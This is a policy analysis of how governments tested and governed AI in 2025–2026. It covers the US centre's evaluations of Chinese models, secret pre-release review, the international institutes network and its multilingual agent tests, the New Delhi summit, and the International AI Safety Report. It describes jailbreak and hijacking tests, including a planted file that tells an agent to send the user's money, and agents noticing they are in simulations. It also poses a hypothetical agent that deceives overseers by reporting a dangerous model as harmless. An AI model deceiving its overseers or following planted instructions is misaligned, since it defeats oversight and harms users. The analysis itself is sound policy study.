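The American models the centre tested all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Hansen, reporting for MeriTalk, pointed out that the centre had left out xAI's Grok, which others had found to produce misinformation and hateful language. Including Grok might have changed the American averages, particularly on misleading answers. The centre's finding therefore does not show that American models in general are more reliable.

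The choice of GPT-5 mini also looks convenient, because it is a small, cheap model and DeepSeek's is a large one. iHLS reports that the centre said it had matched the models by performance, not size. This is a good answer, because people who pay for a model care more about what it can do for the money than about its size. The centre was also fairly generous to DeepSeek elsewhere, since it used the company's most secure model for the headline figures on hijacking and jailbreaking.

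A harder problem is that the centre ran its own copies of DeepSeek's open-weight (downloadable) models instead of using DeepSeek's online service, according to Ticong. A provider can add filters that block some requests before they reach the model or some answers before they reach the user, and a test of downloaded weights misses those filters. GPT-5 and Opus 4 are available only through services, so some of the gap between 94% and 8% may come from comparing a model alone with a complete service. Of the four American models, only gpt-oss is open-weight, which makes it the fairest comparison, but the announcement combines the American results into one figure.

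Testing the downloaded weights instead of DeepSeek's own service was the right way to assess misuse, because a criminal would download the weights to avoid the provider's filters. A small business that uses DeepSeek's service might have more protection than the figures suggest. For the political test, using the weights showed that the narratives were in the model itself and not only in a filter on DeepSeek's website.

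The centre also had a conflict of interest, because its remit includes promoting American industry and it was comparing that industry's products with a competitor's. An independent laboratory would have to declare a similar conflict. Lutnick introduced the results by saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

Outsiders can check part of the work because the DeepSeek weights and many of the benchmarks are public, but they cannot rerun the private benchmarks. The centre's later reports, some of which were less flattering to American companies, are the best evidence on whether its scientists were simply producing what the secretary wanted.

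### Later tests of Chinese models

In November 2025 the centre evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released that month. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* describes it as the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. The centre improved its censorship test by expanding it to four languages, but the scores were therefore not comparable with DeepSeek's, and the two reports cannot show whether Chinese models were becoming more or less likely to repeat the party's views.

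The April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro addressed two earlier objections. NIST reports that the centre committed to a set of benchmarks in advance, so that it could not pick the ones on which the Chinese model did badly. V4 roughly matched American frontier models on the benchmarks that DeepSeek had chosen to publish, but did worse on some that it had not. These included a software engineering test that the centre had kept private, so no developer could have trained a model to pass it.

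The result on cost also changed, and this time the Chinese model was cheaper than others of similar capability. The centre put that finding in a heading, which suggests it was not only trying to advertise American products.

In July 2026 the centre assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), which had signed the Seoul commitments. NIST (2026) published a chart in which 400 points represent a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task. If one model has a 50% chance of solving a task, or odds of one to one, a model 400 points below it has odds of one to ten, or a chance of about 9%. A model 200 points below it has a chance of about 24%. The scale gives readers a single measure of how far one country's models are behind another's, but it hides which tasks account for the difference.

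The centre found that GLM-5.2 helped with developing cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, but seemed to resist hijacking and jailbreaking better than other Chinese open-weight models. Beside these results in the full assessment, the centre warned that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get round its safeguards, however well it does in such tests. The headline results on DeepSeek had not included this warning.

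That month the centre and the British institute jointly tested the hacking ability of another Moonshot model, Kimi K3, on a simulated company network. An attacker must complete a long series of steps, including a software supply-chain attack, before stealing the data. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the leading American models averaged 28.5, according to TechInformed. The later steps are harder, so a model's danger is not proportional to the number of steps it completes.

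The agencies concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if somebody directed it to and gave it initial access. NIST reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying. Unlike in the DeepSeek announcement, a high score in this assessment indicates danger, and by that measure the American models were more dangerous. But their developers can monitor how customers use them and withdraw access, which Moonshot cannot do for a model that people have already downloaded.

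The centre has since assessed GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. Its methods for assessing Chinese models have become more careful, and its reports now focus more on how the models could harm other people.

### Agreements with American developers

The centre's work on American frontier models depends on agreements with their developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024, when the centre was still the AI Safety Institute. Late that year, the institute and its British counterpart tested models from both companies before release and published the results. The tests covered biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development.

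In May 2026 the centre reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (Axios, 2026) described them as a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. Officials wanted to understand how powerful models could affect security before the public could use them. The previous administration's 2024 agreements had the same purpose, and the government was now returning to that method with more companies.

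The centre has not resumed publishing its results for American models. NIST's list of its publications includes no full evaluation of an American frontier model since the renaming, and American models appear only as a baseline for measuring Chinese ones. Companies have released a little information about the centre's tests. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that the centre had found two previously unknown weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, which an attacker could have combined to take control of a user's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within a business day. This was useful work, and the public learned of it because OpenAI chose to disclose it after fixing the problem.

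Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, wrote that the administration told the centre in June 2026 to stop publishing reports on what leading AI models can do. The article relied on another outlet's unnamed sources. The instruction cannot have covered every report, because those on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out the following month. Officials may have meant mainly American models, which would fit the evidence, but they have not published the instruction.

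### The June order and the Anthropic models

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he directed agencies to protect government systems against attacks that use AI and to work with companies to make AI more secure. The order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. It also calls for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release.

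The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on sending sensitive technology abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6. Lawfare, which covers national security law, gives this account in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) and concludes that the administration now has a de facto licensing system for AI models.

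It is fair to describe the framework's effect as "licensing", although developers can still legally decline to take part. The department in charge of the testing centre can also take a product off the market, and a developer can't safely assume that declining would have no bearing on that decision. The weakness of voluntary testing in 2025 was that companies could refuse it. By the summer of 2026 they had good reason to take part, but the public had no published standard for judging whether the government was using its power consistently.

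### A framework that only companies can read

The White House finished the framework by its 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The framework was supposed to help developers and officials decide whether a model was covered, and to set rules for confidentiality, cybersecurity and the protection of companies' intellectual property.

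On 4 August, officials went through the AI framework with companies in Washington. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that day that the White House did not plan to publish it and would give the details only to participants. Forlini (2026) also reported in Fortune that only a select group of companies would know how the vetting worked.

Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from people who described them to Axios. The framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither of those terms clearly. During the 30-day review, the models are to stay in high-security environments, with limits on who can use them and detailed logs of who does. Officials from several parts of the government take part, so no single office is responsible. These officials encouraged companies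 to hand over models nearly ready for release, which makes the tests more realistic but leaves little time to fix serious problems.

Open models are exempt from review under the framework. A government cannot recall a model that people have downloaded, which gives the exemption some logic but is also an argument for testing open models before release, when testing can still make a difference. The centre publishes reports on Chinese open models after their release, and the government reviews American closed models in secret before release. American open models get no such review, and none has so far had a published report of its own.

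Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. According to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), it also wanted to know which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was using. In its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), it argued that the records would lose their value within weeks, because models were already going through the review and Congress was about to decide whether to renew legal protections needed for GOLD EAGLE, a related clearinghouse.

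The government first released 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to the AI critic Gary Marcus (2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it had found 30 relevant records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none. It refused despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

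The government did have to provide an index of the records it withheld. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a blog post that links to the official letter, reports that the index includes a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government claimed three exemptions for it. Exemption 1 protects classified information, Exemption 3 covers material that other laws keep secret, and Exemption 5 mostly covers internal deliberations. The use of Exemption 5 is surprising because the document was finished and officials had gone through it with companies.

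### Loss of control as a cybersecurity problem

Lutnick left loss of control out of the centre's tasks in 2025, but by late 2026 American officials were discussing it regularly, usually as a form of hacking.

The October guidance on control incidents, co-written by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the civilian body that protects American networks, is the clearest case. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) notes that the guidance's ten practices follow the usual order of cybersecurity work: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The practices are voluntary. NIST's report on its incident workshop takes a similar approach and includes a proposal to update the agency's existing guidelines for responding to cyberattacks (NIST).

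On 29 September Trump announced a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities after meeting the heads of large technology firms. The companies that signed agreed to keep internal controls that make their technology behave as intended, and to have outside auditors check that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". According to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026), Trump called the agreement "morally binding". The agreement has no penalties, and companies can apparently choose their own auditors and keep the findings private. The auditors are at least supposed to look for models that misbehave without an attacker, once a standard example of a safety problem.

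Five days later Trump announced a federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'...*, 2026). Choosing an intelligence official rather than the head of a science agency or a regulator suggests that Trump saw AI risk as a matter of national security, and it makes detailed public reports less likely.

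So loss of control has partly returned as a security concern. Security agencies are well equipped to deal with an agent that breaks into a server or copies data without permission, because the damage looks like an ordinary intrusion and shows up in the same logs. They are less well equipped for an AI system that deceives its overseers while using only the access they gave it. For example, an agent that helps test other models might report that a dangerous one is harmless. Network monitoring would give no cause for alarm, because the agent would not have broken into anything. The ministers at Seoul and Biden, in his order, had both warned of such deception.

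The published tests have a similar limit. The Kimi K3 assessment measured what the model could do when people told it to attack. Loss of control also depends on what a model does without being told to, which testers must measure separately. The British institute has published such results for named American models, but the American centre has not.

### What outsiders cannot check

Officials have some good reasons for secrecy. A detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help criminals do the same. Developers who know a test's questions could train their models to pass it. Developers also will not share unreleased products with a government that publishes their secrets. Axios reported that the June order makes the tests of advanced cyber capabilities classified.

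These reasons justify withholding test questions and methods of attack, but they are much weaker for the rules of the programme. A criminal would gain little from knowing how the government defines a "covered" model or which law it relies on. The centre has also published the cyber scores of Chinese models, with American ones for comparison, so officials evidently do not consider every such result too dangerous to publish. The British institute reports how long its experts needed to break a model's safeguards without explaining how they did it.

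Nobody outside the process knows how many models the government has reviewed, whether any did badly, or whether a developer changed a product as a result. Outsiders also don't know whether the reviewers test for deception or dangerous biology, or only for hacking. The identities of the "trusted partners" who may get early access to the models are secret, and Axios could not establish whether they include foreign governments. If an American model had a serious accident, the public could not find out whether the reviewers had missed the problem, had found it and been overruled, or had never looked.

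Secrecy also makes it impossible to compare how the old institute and the new centre carried out their most important task, testing American models. The government may now be testing these models far more thoroughly than in 2024, with more companies, classified methods and help from the intelligence agencies. It may also be testing them for fewer risks. The published work is mostly about Chinese models, so it provides little evidence for either possibility.

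The centre is still working publicly to improve the science of testing. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the centre's draft guidance on measuring "uplift", the extra ability users gain, which is open for comment until February 2027. Other laboratories will be able to use these methods, but publishing them doesn't reveal what happened when the government used its own.

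### Labels for the tests

The labels in the table below are based on the centre's remit and its work up to late 2026. The right-hand column gives the public results. The table leaves out political slant in American models and effects on jobs, which the action plan and Trump's order gave to other bodies. Foreign influence is the main subject added in 2025, and it is now one of the better documented subjects for Chinese models.

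| Risk | Label | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Studied | Detailed results for Chinese models, with American models as a comparison |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Studied | How often GLM-5.2 blocked sensitive biology questions |
| Hijacking and jailbreaking | Studied | Results for DeepSeek's models and GLM-5.2 |
| Foreign influence | Studied | Tests for Chinese Communist Party narratives |
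| Backdoors in foreign models | Studied | In the remit, but without a result in the DeepSeek announcement |
| Loss of control | Studied | Guidance on incidents, but no test of how named models behave unprompted |
| Accidental harm | Studied | A workshop report, but no tests of models |
| Unequal treatment of groups | Not mentioned | Nothing since the renaming |
| Privacy | Not mentioned | Only the theft of login details in hijacking tests |
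| Environmental harm | Not mentioned | Nothing since the renaming |

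## The network of institutes and the 2026 New Delhi summit

### Ten members and a first agenda

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has eight members besides Britain and the United States: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. Its activities are therefore a fair measure of how far the 2025 turn spread.

The United States hosted the network's first meeting in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, two weeks after Trump won the presidential election, and served as its first chair. According to ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024), the members chose three subjects: the risks of synthetic content (AI-generated text, images, audio and video), the testing of foundation models, and risk assessment for advanced AI. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced more than $11 million for research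 on synthetic content, the findings of a first joint test, and a joint statement on risk assessment.

Synthetic content was the only specific risk on this agenda. The other two subjects were methods that members could apply to any risks they chose.

### Testing agents in nine languages

In February 2025, the members published a second joint test, which examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the test, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) by Australia's Department of Industry. GovInsider reported in *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives* that it covered five categories of harm and ten languages, including Cantonese and Telugu.

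The third joint test was the largest and dealt with AI agents. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) announced it in July 2025, when the network met in Vancouver. Singapore led the half on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) led the half on cyberattacks.

Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, describe how the Singapore half worked. The researchers put together 156 tasks, mostly from public collections, with some new ones on fraud from Kenya. They translated the tasks from English into eight other languages and gave them to two agents with simulated tools, so that nothing the agents did could hurt anybody. There were three kinds of task:

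- A malicious request, such as finding a fake passport. The agent passed only if it refused outright.
- A harmless request with a hijacking attempt hidden in it, such as a file telling the agent to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent had to ignore it.
- A harmless request that could go wrong by accident. For example, the user asked the agent to post some tweets from a file, and one of them contained a password. The agent had to leave it out or ask first.

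The last kind has no attacker, so it is an accident rather than deliberate harm. The network was still testing for accidents five months after Britain renamed its institute.

Both agents did badly. The larger, a closed model, passed 46% of the tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% depending on the language. The smaller, an open-weight model, averaged 23%. In the previous test, where models only had to hold a conversation, the best pass rates were about 99%. The two tests used different models and topics, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that agents are harder to make safe than chatbots.

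The pass rates also make the agents look more dangerous than they were. An agent failed if it refused a harmless request, and on some tasks it failed if it could not get its tools to work. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. An incompetent agent could therefore get the same score as a dangerous one, and a government would want to be able to tell them apart.

The researchers found no consistent pattern across languages. English was slightly ahead overall, at about 40%, but not for both models or every kind of task. They ran each combination of model and language only once, and a gap of two percentage points is about three tasks.

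Two further AI models and people fluent in each language judged every attempt. The AI judges disagreed with the people in about 23% and 28% of cases on average, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, and were usually too lenient. In one task, the user asked an agent to move money out of stolen accounts, and the AI judges classed the request as harmless. Disagreement tended to be highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. This is the exercise's most important finding for other tests, because many of them, including the British institute's own test of criminal requests, also use a model as the grader to avoid the delay and expense of using people.

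Some agents noticed that they were in a simulation. One invented an identity for a Social Security application and then advised the user to handle such simulations "responsibly and ethically". Seah and colleagues counted at least seven such cases in English alone. An agent that believes it is in a simulation may behave better or worse than it would in real use.

In the cyberattack half, Britain, the EU and Australia tested two open models on hacking exercises under varying conditions. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process hardly improved its results. The agents ran into faults in the test machines in 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so their scores may understate their abilities.

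The organisers cared more about learning how to test than about the results, and they did not name the models. A company choosing an agent cannot use a score for "Model A". The American centre, by contrast, named DeepSeek.

The United States is not among the listed participants in the second or third test. The Trump administration is a more plausible explanation for its absence from the third than from the second, which came out only three weeks after Trump took office.

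### The network drops "safety" from its name

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. The UK government then announced, in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, that the group had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and that Britain would coordinate it. The new name dropped the word "safety", as the news service MLex noted in its headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025).

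In its announcement, Britain attributed the name change to "evolving priorities" and the need for testing to keep pace with the technology. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, talked about trust helping people adopt AI. Neither reason explains what was wrong with the old name, since a safety institute can also measure things. The likelier cause seems to be that the network's coordinator and its founding chair had both removed "safety" from their own institutes' names that year, though neither government gave this as a reason.

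The British and American governments also described the network differently. Britain stressed trust and adoption. In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the American centre said it took part to advance practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

Some of the change in the network's work came before its new name, since the third joint test was already mostly about method. In February 2026 the members published UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, which lists eight points of agreement from the San Diego meeting. Most are sensible rules for any laboratory, such as deciding what a test is for, reporting uncertainty and checking the transcripts for errors. One restates the lesson of the joint tests that safeguards may work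 differently in other languages and cultures.

Risk assessment was one of the network's three subjects in 2024, but fifteen months later its members had not agreed on whether evaluations should use "risk models", meaning accounts of how the thing being measured could lead to real harm. They left this on their list of open questions. Some participants pointed out that many tests measure only performance, which can be useful in itself. A hospital choosing a model, for example, needs to know how accurate it is.

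The first full guide followed in July 2026. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), named after the network's new initials, is for outside evaluators who run existing tests with automatic grading. The members left several kinds of test out of its scope:

| Left out of the guide | Where it is needed |
|---|---|
| Attempts to break a model's safeguards | Misuse by criminals |
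| Tests of agents | Unauthorised actions, accidents, hijacking |
| Tests of how a model tends to behave | Loss of control |
| Studies of how much AI helps its users | Biological and chemical weapons |

This is less alarming than it looks, because the members chose the tests that new evaluators are likely to run first, referred readers to other guidance on agents and on studies of users, and said they might cover the rest later. After meeting in Seoul that month, they planned to turn to agents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Still, they had tested agents together a year earlier, so they could have started with agents.

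A small example in the guide shows how the subject has shifted. Hiring tools were once the standard illustration of unfair AI, but the guide uses one to explain that a company's goals affect how it should test, not to discuss unfair treatment. One firm may worry about missing strong candidates and another about letting weak ones through.

Synthetic content, the one danger on the original agenda, is absent from the network's announcements of 2026.

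### Institutes that kept the old word

Members of the network did not have to follow its change of name. Singapore's and Canada's institutes were still publishing as AI Safety Institutes in July 2026, and Seah and colleagues had used the same term for South Korea's body in January.

The institutes that kept "safety" in their names still work on security. The Canadian institute, writing for the network on what evaluators should publish, argued for as much openness as possible but would withhold test data on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards. Singapore's half of the agent test covered fraud, which is also on the British list, but unlike that list it gave equal attention to ordinary mishaps.

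China is outside the network. Shortly before the Paris summit it put forward the China AI Safety and Development Association, which an event page called "the Chinese equivalent of the AI Safety Institute", according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?*. Its members include state-backed laboratories and government-affiliated think tanks. The newsletter AI Safety in China questioned what authority the association had in China and whether it could test models.

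Chinese standards writers have been clearer about the risks. The country's most influential AI standards body released its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in September 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). China Daily reported that Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, said on the Chinese internet regulator's website that the core aim had become keeping the technology under human control. Lutnick had left loss of control out of the American centre's tasks three months before the framework's release.

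Wang also said the framework protects "social stability". Chinese officials use that phrase to justify censorship, so Chinese "safety" is hard to compare with British or American "safety". Officials in Beijing might well credit DeepSeek for the party narratives that the American centre counted against it. The Chinese word in these titles, *anquan*, means both safety and security, as *sécurité* does in French.

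*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) gives the broadest recent list. It was published in November by the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation with close ties to the Chinese government. Two of the three people who led the work are at Beijing institutions and the third is at Cambridge, and contributors came from Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu as well as European safety groups. They wrote as scholars and not for any government, so the paper is at most loosely comparable to a commissioned assessment.

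They sort the risks into five groups: crime and misuse, false information, failures in critical systems, slow social effects, and catastrophe. They judge that the first three already do substantial harm. They have less evidence about catastrophe, but warn that nobody can yet guarantee that an AI much more capable than people would stay under control. They want tests for dangerous abilities before release. They leave out military uses.

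| Risk | British institute | Singapore's half of the agent test | Qiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattack | Yes | No, Britain led that half | Yes |
| Help with weapons | Yes | No | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes | No | Yes |
| Accidents | On the agenda, little published | Yes | Yes, in critical systems |
| Jobs | One pilot study | No | Yes |
| Unequal opportunities between groups | Sent to a government department | No | Yes |

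The gaps in Singapore's column mean little because it describes one test, while the other two columns describe whole programmes. The last two rows are more informative. Qiao and colleagues treat employment and inequality as risks of frontier AI, alongside weapons. They cite the Bank of Korea, which found that employment among people aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026, and that 268,000 of those jobs were in industries highly exposed to AI. The bank could not say how much of the fall AI had caused.

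They also assessed how prepared 24 countries are. Fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Governments have neglected this ongoing counting of harm since the Bletchley summit.

### What the New Delhi declaration asks for

India held the fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) puts attendance at some 300,000 and describes the event as closer to a trade show than a policy conference. TIME made a similar comparison. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the summits have moved from existential risk to AI's real-world effects.

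The New Delhi declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), does not contain the words "safety" or "risk". Even the Paris signatories had written of advancing "Trust and Safety". The closest passage, headed "Secure and Trusted AI", recommends industry-led voluntary measures, technical solutions, and policies that allow innovation.

The organisers had used the words "safe" and "safety" during the preparations. One of the summit's seven working groups dealt with "safe and trusted AI", according to the Carnegie Endowment, and the programme in CeRAI's *IndiaAI Impact Summit 2026* included a discussion of an "AI Safety Commons". The declaration has a "Trusted AI Commons" instead. The draft that EU officials circulated on 10 February, in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), already contained both new terms. It is not publicly known who asked for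 them.

The signatories of the declaration asked for almost no evidence. They noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important", without saying who should do it. They recognised AI's growing demand for energy but offered a playbook on infrastructure, whereas the signatories in Paris had backed an observatory. They wanted people to learn new skills, which helps those who lose their jobs but does not measure how many do. They did not mention the International AI Safety Report, whose new edition Bengio presented at the same summit.

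The Paris and New Delhi texts agree on innovation, though the New Delhi text puts more weight on spreading AI quickly. They also share the aim of inclusion but word it differently. The Paris statement has "inclusive" in its title, while the New Delhi text does not use the word and refers instead to affordable access and lifting up "all sections of society".

Much of the summit's useful content is in side agreements. The Trusted AI Commons is to be an open store of tests, auditing tools and methods for reducing bias, mainly for countries with few resources. If somebody keeps it up to date, it could help a country check a chatbot in its own language. By the time of the summit, 22 countries and UNICEF had endorsed the commons, according to CPPR's *India AI Summit*. The organisers also published a document on child safety, listed in IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes*.

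In the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, AI companies voluntarily promised to publish data on how people use AI, as evidence about jobs and skills, and to improve testing in under-represented languages (Fortune, 2026). The usage data could fill a serious gap, because only the companies can see what millions of people ask their models to do. But the companies will choose what to release, and the data cannot show what happened to workers who were dismissed. Unlike the Seoul commitments, the New Delhi commitments do not require thresholds for severe risks.

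The best defence of the summit comes from Brookings: much of the world wants AI and fears being shut out by cost, by regulation or by systems that do not suit local needs. For such a government, lack of access is a more pressing problem than a model that might escape control, though its citizens will still be exposed to whatever risks the richer countries fail to test for.

### Why the United States and Britain signed

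The ministry lists 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development as endorsers. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) gave 89 countries and the EU, probably from an earlier list. China endorsed the text although, according to TIME, it was "all but absent" from the summit, which fell in the week of Chinese New Year. Every member of the testing network signed, including the United States and Britain. Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel also signed, and a text that all four can accept is unlikely to commit any signatory to much.

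The US position had not softened. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said at the summit that the United States would "totally reject global governance of AI", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). Brookings suggests that the administration can accept cooperation as long as it is voluntary and non-binding, and the drafters of the New Delhi text used the word "voluntary" ten times. They also left out "inclusive", "diversity" and "governance", wording that had reportedly put the Americans off in Paris.

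Britain's signature is harder to explain. It had refused to sign the Paris statement, complaining that the text was not clear enough on global governance and had too little on national security. The New Delhi declaration has even less on governance, and its passage on security does not mention weapons or cyberattacks. Before the summit, the UK government (2026) had said it would promote AI's benefits for growth, jobs and public services, and the declaration fits that aim well. But if Britain had refused in Paris only because of its stated objections, it should have refused again in New Delhi. Britain and the United States both signed this time, which gives some support to the suspicion, denied by Downing Street at the time, that the American position had influenced Britain's decision in Paris.

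Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. Brookings reported in March 2026 that the summit had no theme yet, and asked what would come after "safety, action, and impact".

### Labels for the network and the summit

The network's column covers its agenda and publications since 2024. The summit's column covers the declaration and the agreements made alongside it. "Studied" only loosely describes how the New Delhi summit treated energy, as it did with some concerns in Paris.

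| Risk | Network | New Delhi summit |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Studied, in the test of agents | Not mentioned |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Not mentioned, except as test data to keep secret | Not mentioned |
| Loss of control | Excluded in writing: the 2026 guide omits tests of how models tend to behave | Not mentioned |
| Fraud and leaks of personal data | Studied, in the test of agents | Not mentioned |
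| Accidental harm | Studied, in the test of agents | Not mentioned |
| Synthetic content | Studied, on the 2024 agenda only | Not mentioned |
| Weaker safeguards in some languages | Studied, in two joint tests | Handed to another body: AI companies |
| Bias between groups of people | Not mentioned | Handed to another body: the Trusted AI Commons |
| Effects on jobs | Not mentioned | Handed to another body: AI companies |
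| Energy use | Not mentioned | Studied, without any measurement |

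## The International AI Safety Report before and after

The International AI Safety Report is the best place to see how governments' shared assessment of AI has changed, though the signatories in New Delhi did not mention it. Bengio chaired both full editions under the mandate from Bletchley. Each came out shortly before a summit, the first in January 2025 before Paris and the second on 3 February 2026 before New Delhi. Both have a chapter on risks, so a reader can compare their tables of contents line by line.

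### What the risk chapters contain

The page counts below come from the tables of contents of the 2025 report (Bengio) and the 2026 report (Bengio and colleagues). Each count runs from a section's first page to the page before the next section starts.

| Subject | Pages in 2025 | Pages in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fake content and crime | 5 | 5 |
| Manipulation | 5 | 7 |
| Cyberattack | 7 | 7 |
| Biological and chemical weapons | 9 | 7 |
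| Reliability | 4 | 5 |
| Bias | 8 | No section |
| Loss of control | 10 | 8 |
| Effects on jobs | 9 | 5 |
| Global divide in AI research | 4 | No section |
| Market concentration | 5 | No section |
| Environment | 11 | No section |
| Privacy | 5 | No section |
| Copyright | 5 | No section |
| Human autonomy | No section | 7 |
| Open-weight models | 8 | Moved to the chapter on risk management |
| Whole chapter | 95 | 51 |

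Six subjects that had their own sections in the 2025 chapter no longer have them. Those sections filled 38 of the chapter's 95 pages, or 40%. The chapter's longest section was on the environment, a page longer than the section on loss of control.

The seven subjects with sections in both editions went from 49 pages in total to 44. Weapons and loss of control each lost two pages, and jobs lost four. The cuts to other subjects therefore did not make room for these seven. Page counts are a rough measure, since the layout may have changed and a short section can be a good one.

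The cuts still changed the balance of the chapter. Both editions sort risks into three groups: malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks, which come from the widespread use of AI across society. Malicious use, where people intend harm, filled 26 pages in both editions, but its share of the chapter rose from 27% in 2025 to 51% in 2026. Coverage of systemic risks shrank from 39 pages to 12.

The new section, on human autonomy, doesn't fit this pattern, because people's ability to make informed choices and act on them can be harmed without an attacker. Bengio and colleagues report early evidence that relying on AI tools can weaken critical thinking. They also report that AI companion apps have tens of millions of users, a small share of whom show signs of growing loneliness and less contact with other people. The British institute was studying the same subject after it put "security" in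 its name.

### Traces of the dropped subjects

Some of the six subjects still appear in the second edition, usually in a different role. For example, Bengio and colleagues mention energy in their summary as a possible bottleneck for AI's progress, which is a problem more for developers than for the climate.

The later report describes the global AI divide as a difference in use. In some countries more than half the population uses AI, while in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably below 10%. The 2025 section on the divide was about who can do AI research and development. A country could close the gap in use without closing the gap in research and development.

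On market concentration, the opening chapter puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. This helps to explain why few companies try, but the chapter presents it as background on how AI is made. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote in a foreword that the edition reviews the "concentration of power", though no section has that title.

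The only bias mentioned in the 2026 summary is "automation bias", the habit of trusting a machine's answer without checking it. Unequal harm appears under other headings. The opening chapter notes that models do worse in languages that are rare in their training data. The press release, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026), cites a study in which 19 of 20 popular "nudify" apps specialised in simulated undressing of women. It treats such images as a matter of crime, but they also invade privacy and harm mostly women.

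The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report had two sections on privacy, with five pages on risks and six on technical methods for protecting it. No section of the 2026 edition has privacy in its title.

A passing mention of a risk is much less useful than a section, because each section in the 2026 edition covers changes since the last edition, the main difficulties for policymakers, and gaps in the evidence. A ministry that wants to know the gaps in the evidence on AI bias will have to consult the 2025 edition or another source.

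### The reasons Bengio gave

Bengio and colleagues openly narrowed the report's scope. They say they focus on "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and a footnote says this "makes the scope of this Report narrower than that of the 2025 Report". The footnote lists bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as subjects the earlier edition had addressed. It doesn't mention the research divide or market concentration, but it introduces the list with "such as", so the list may not be complete.

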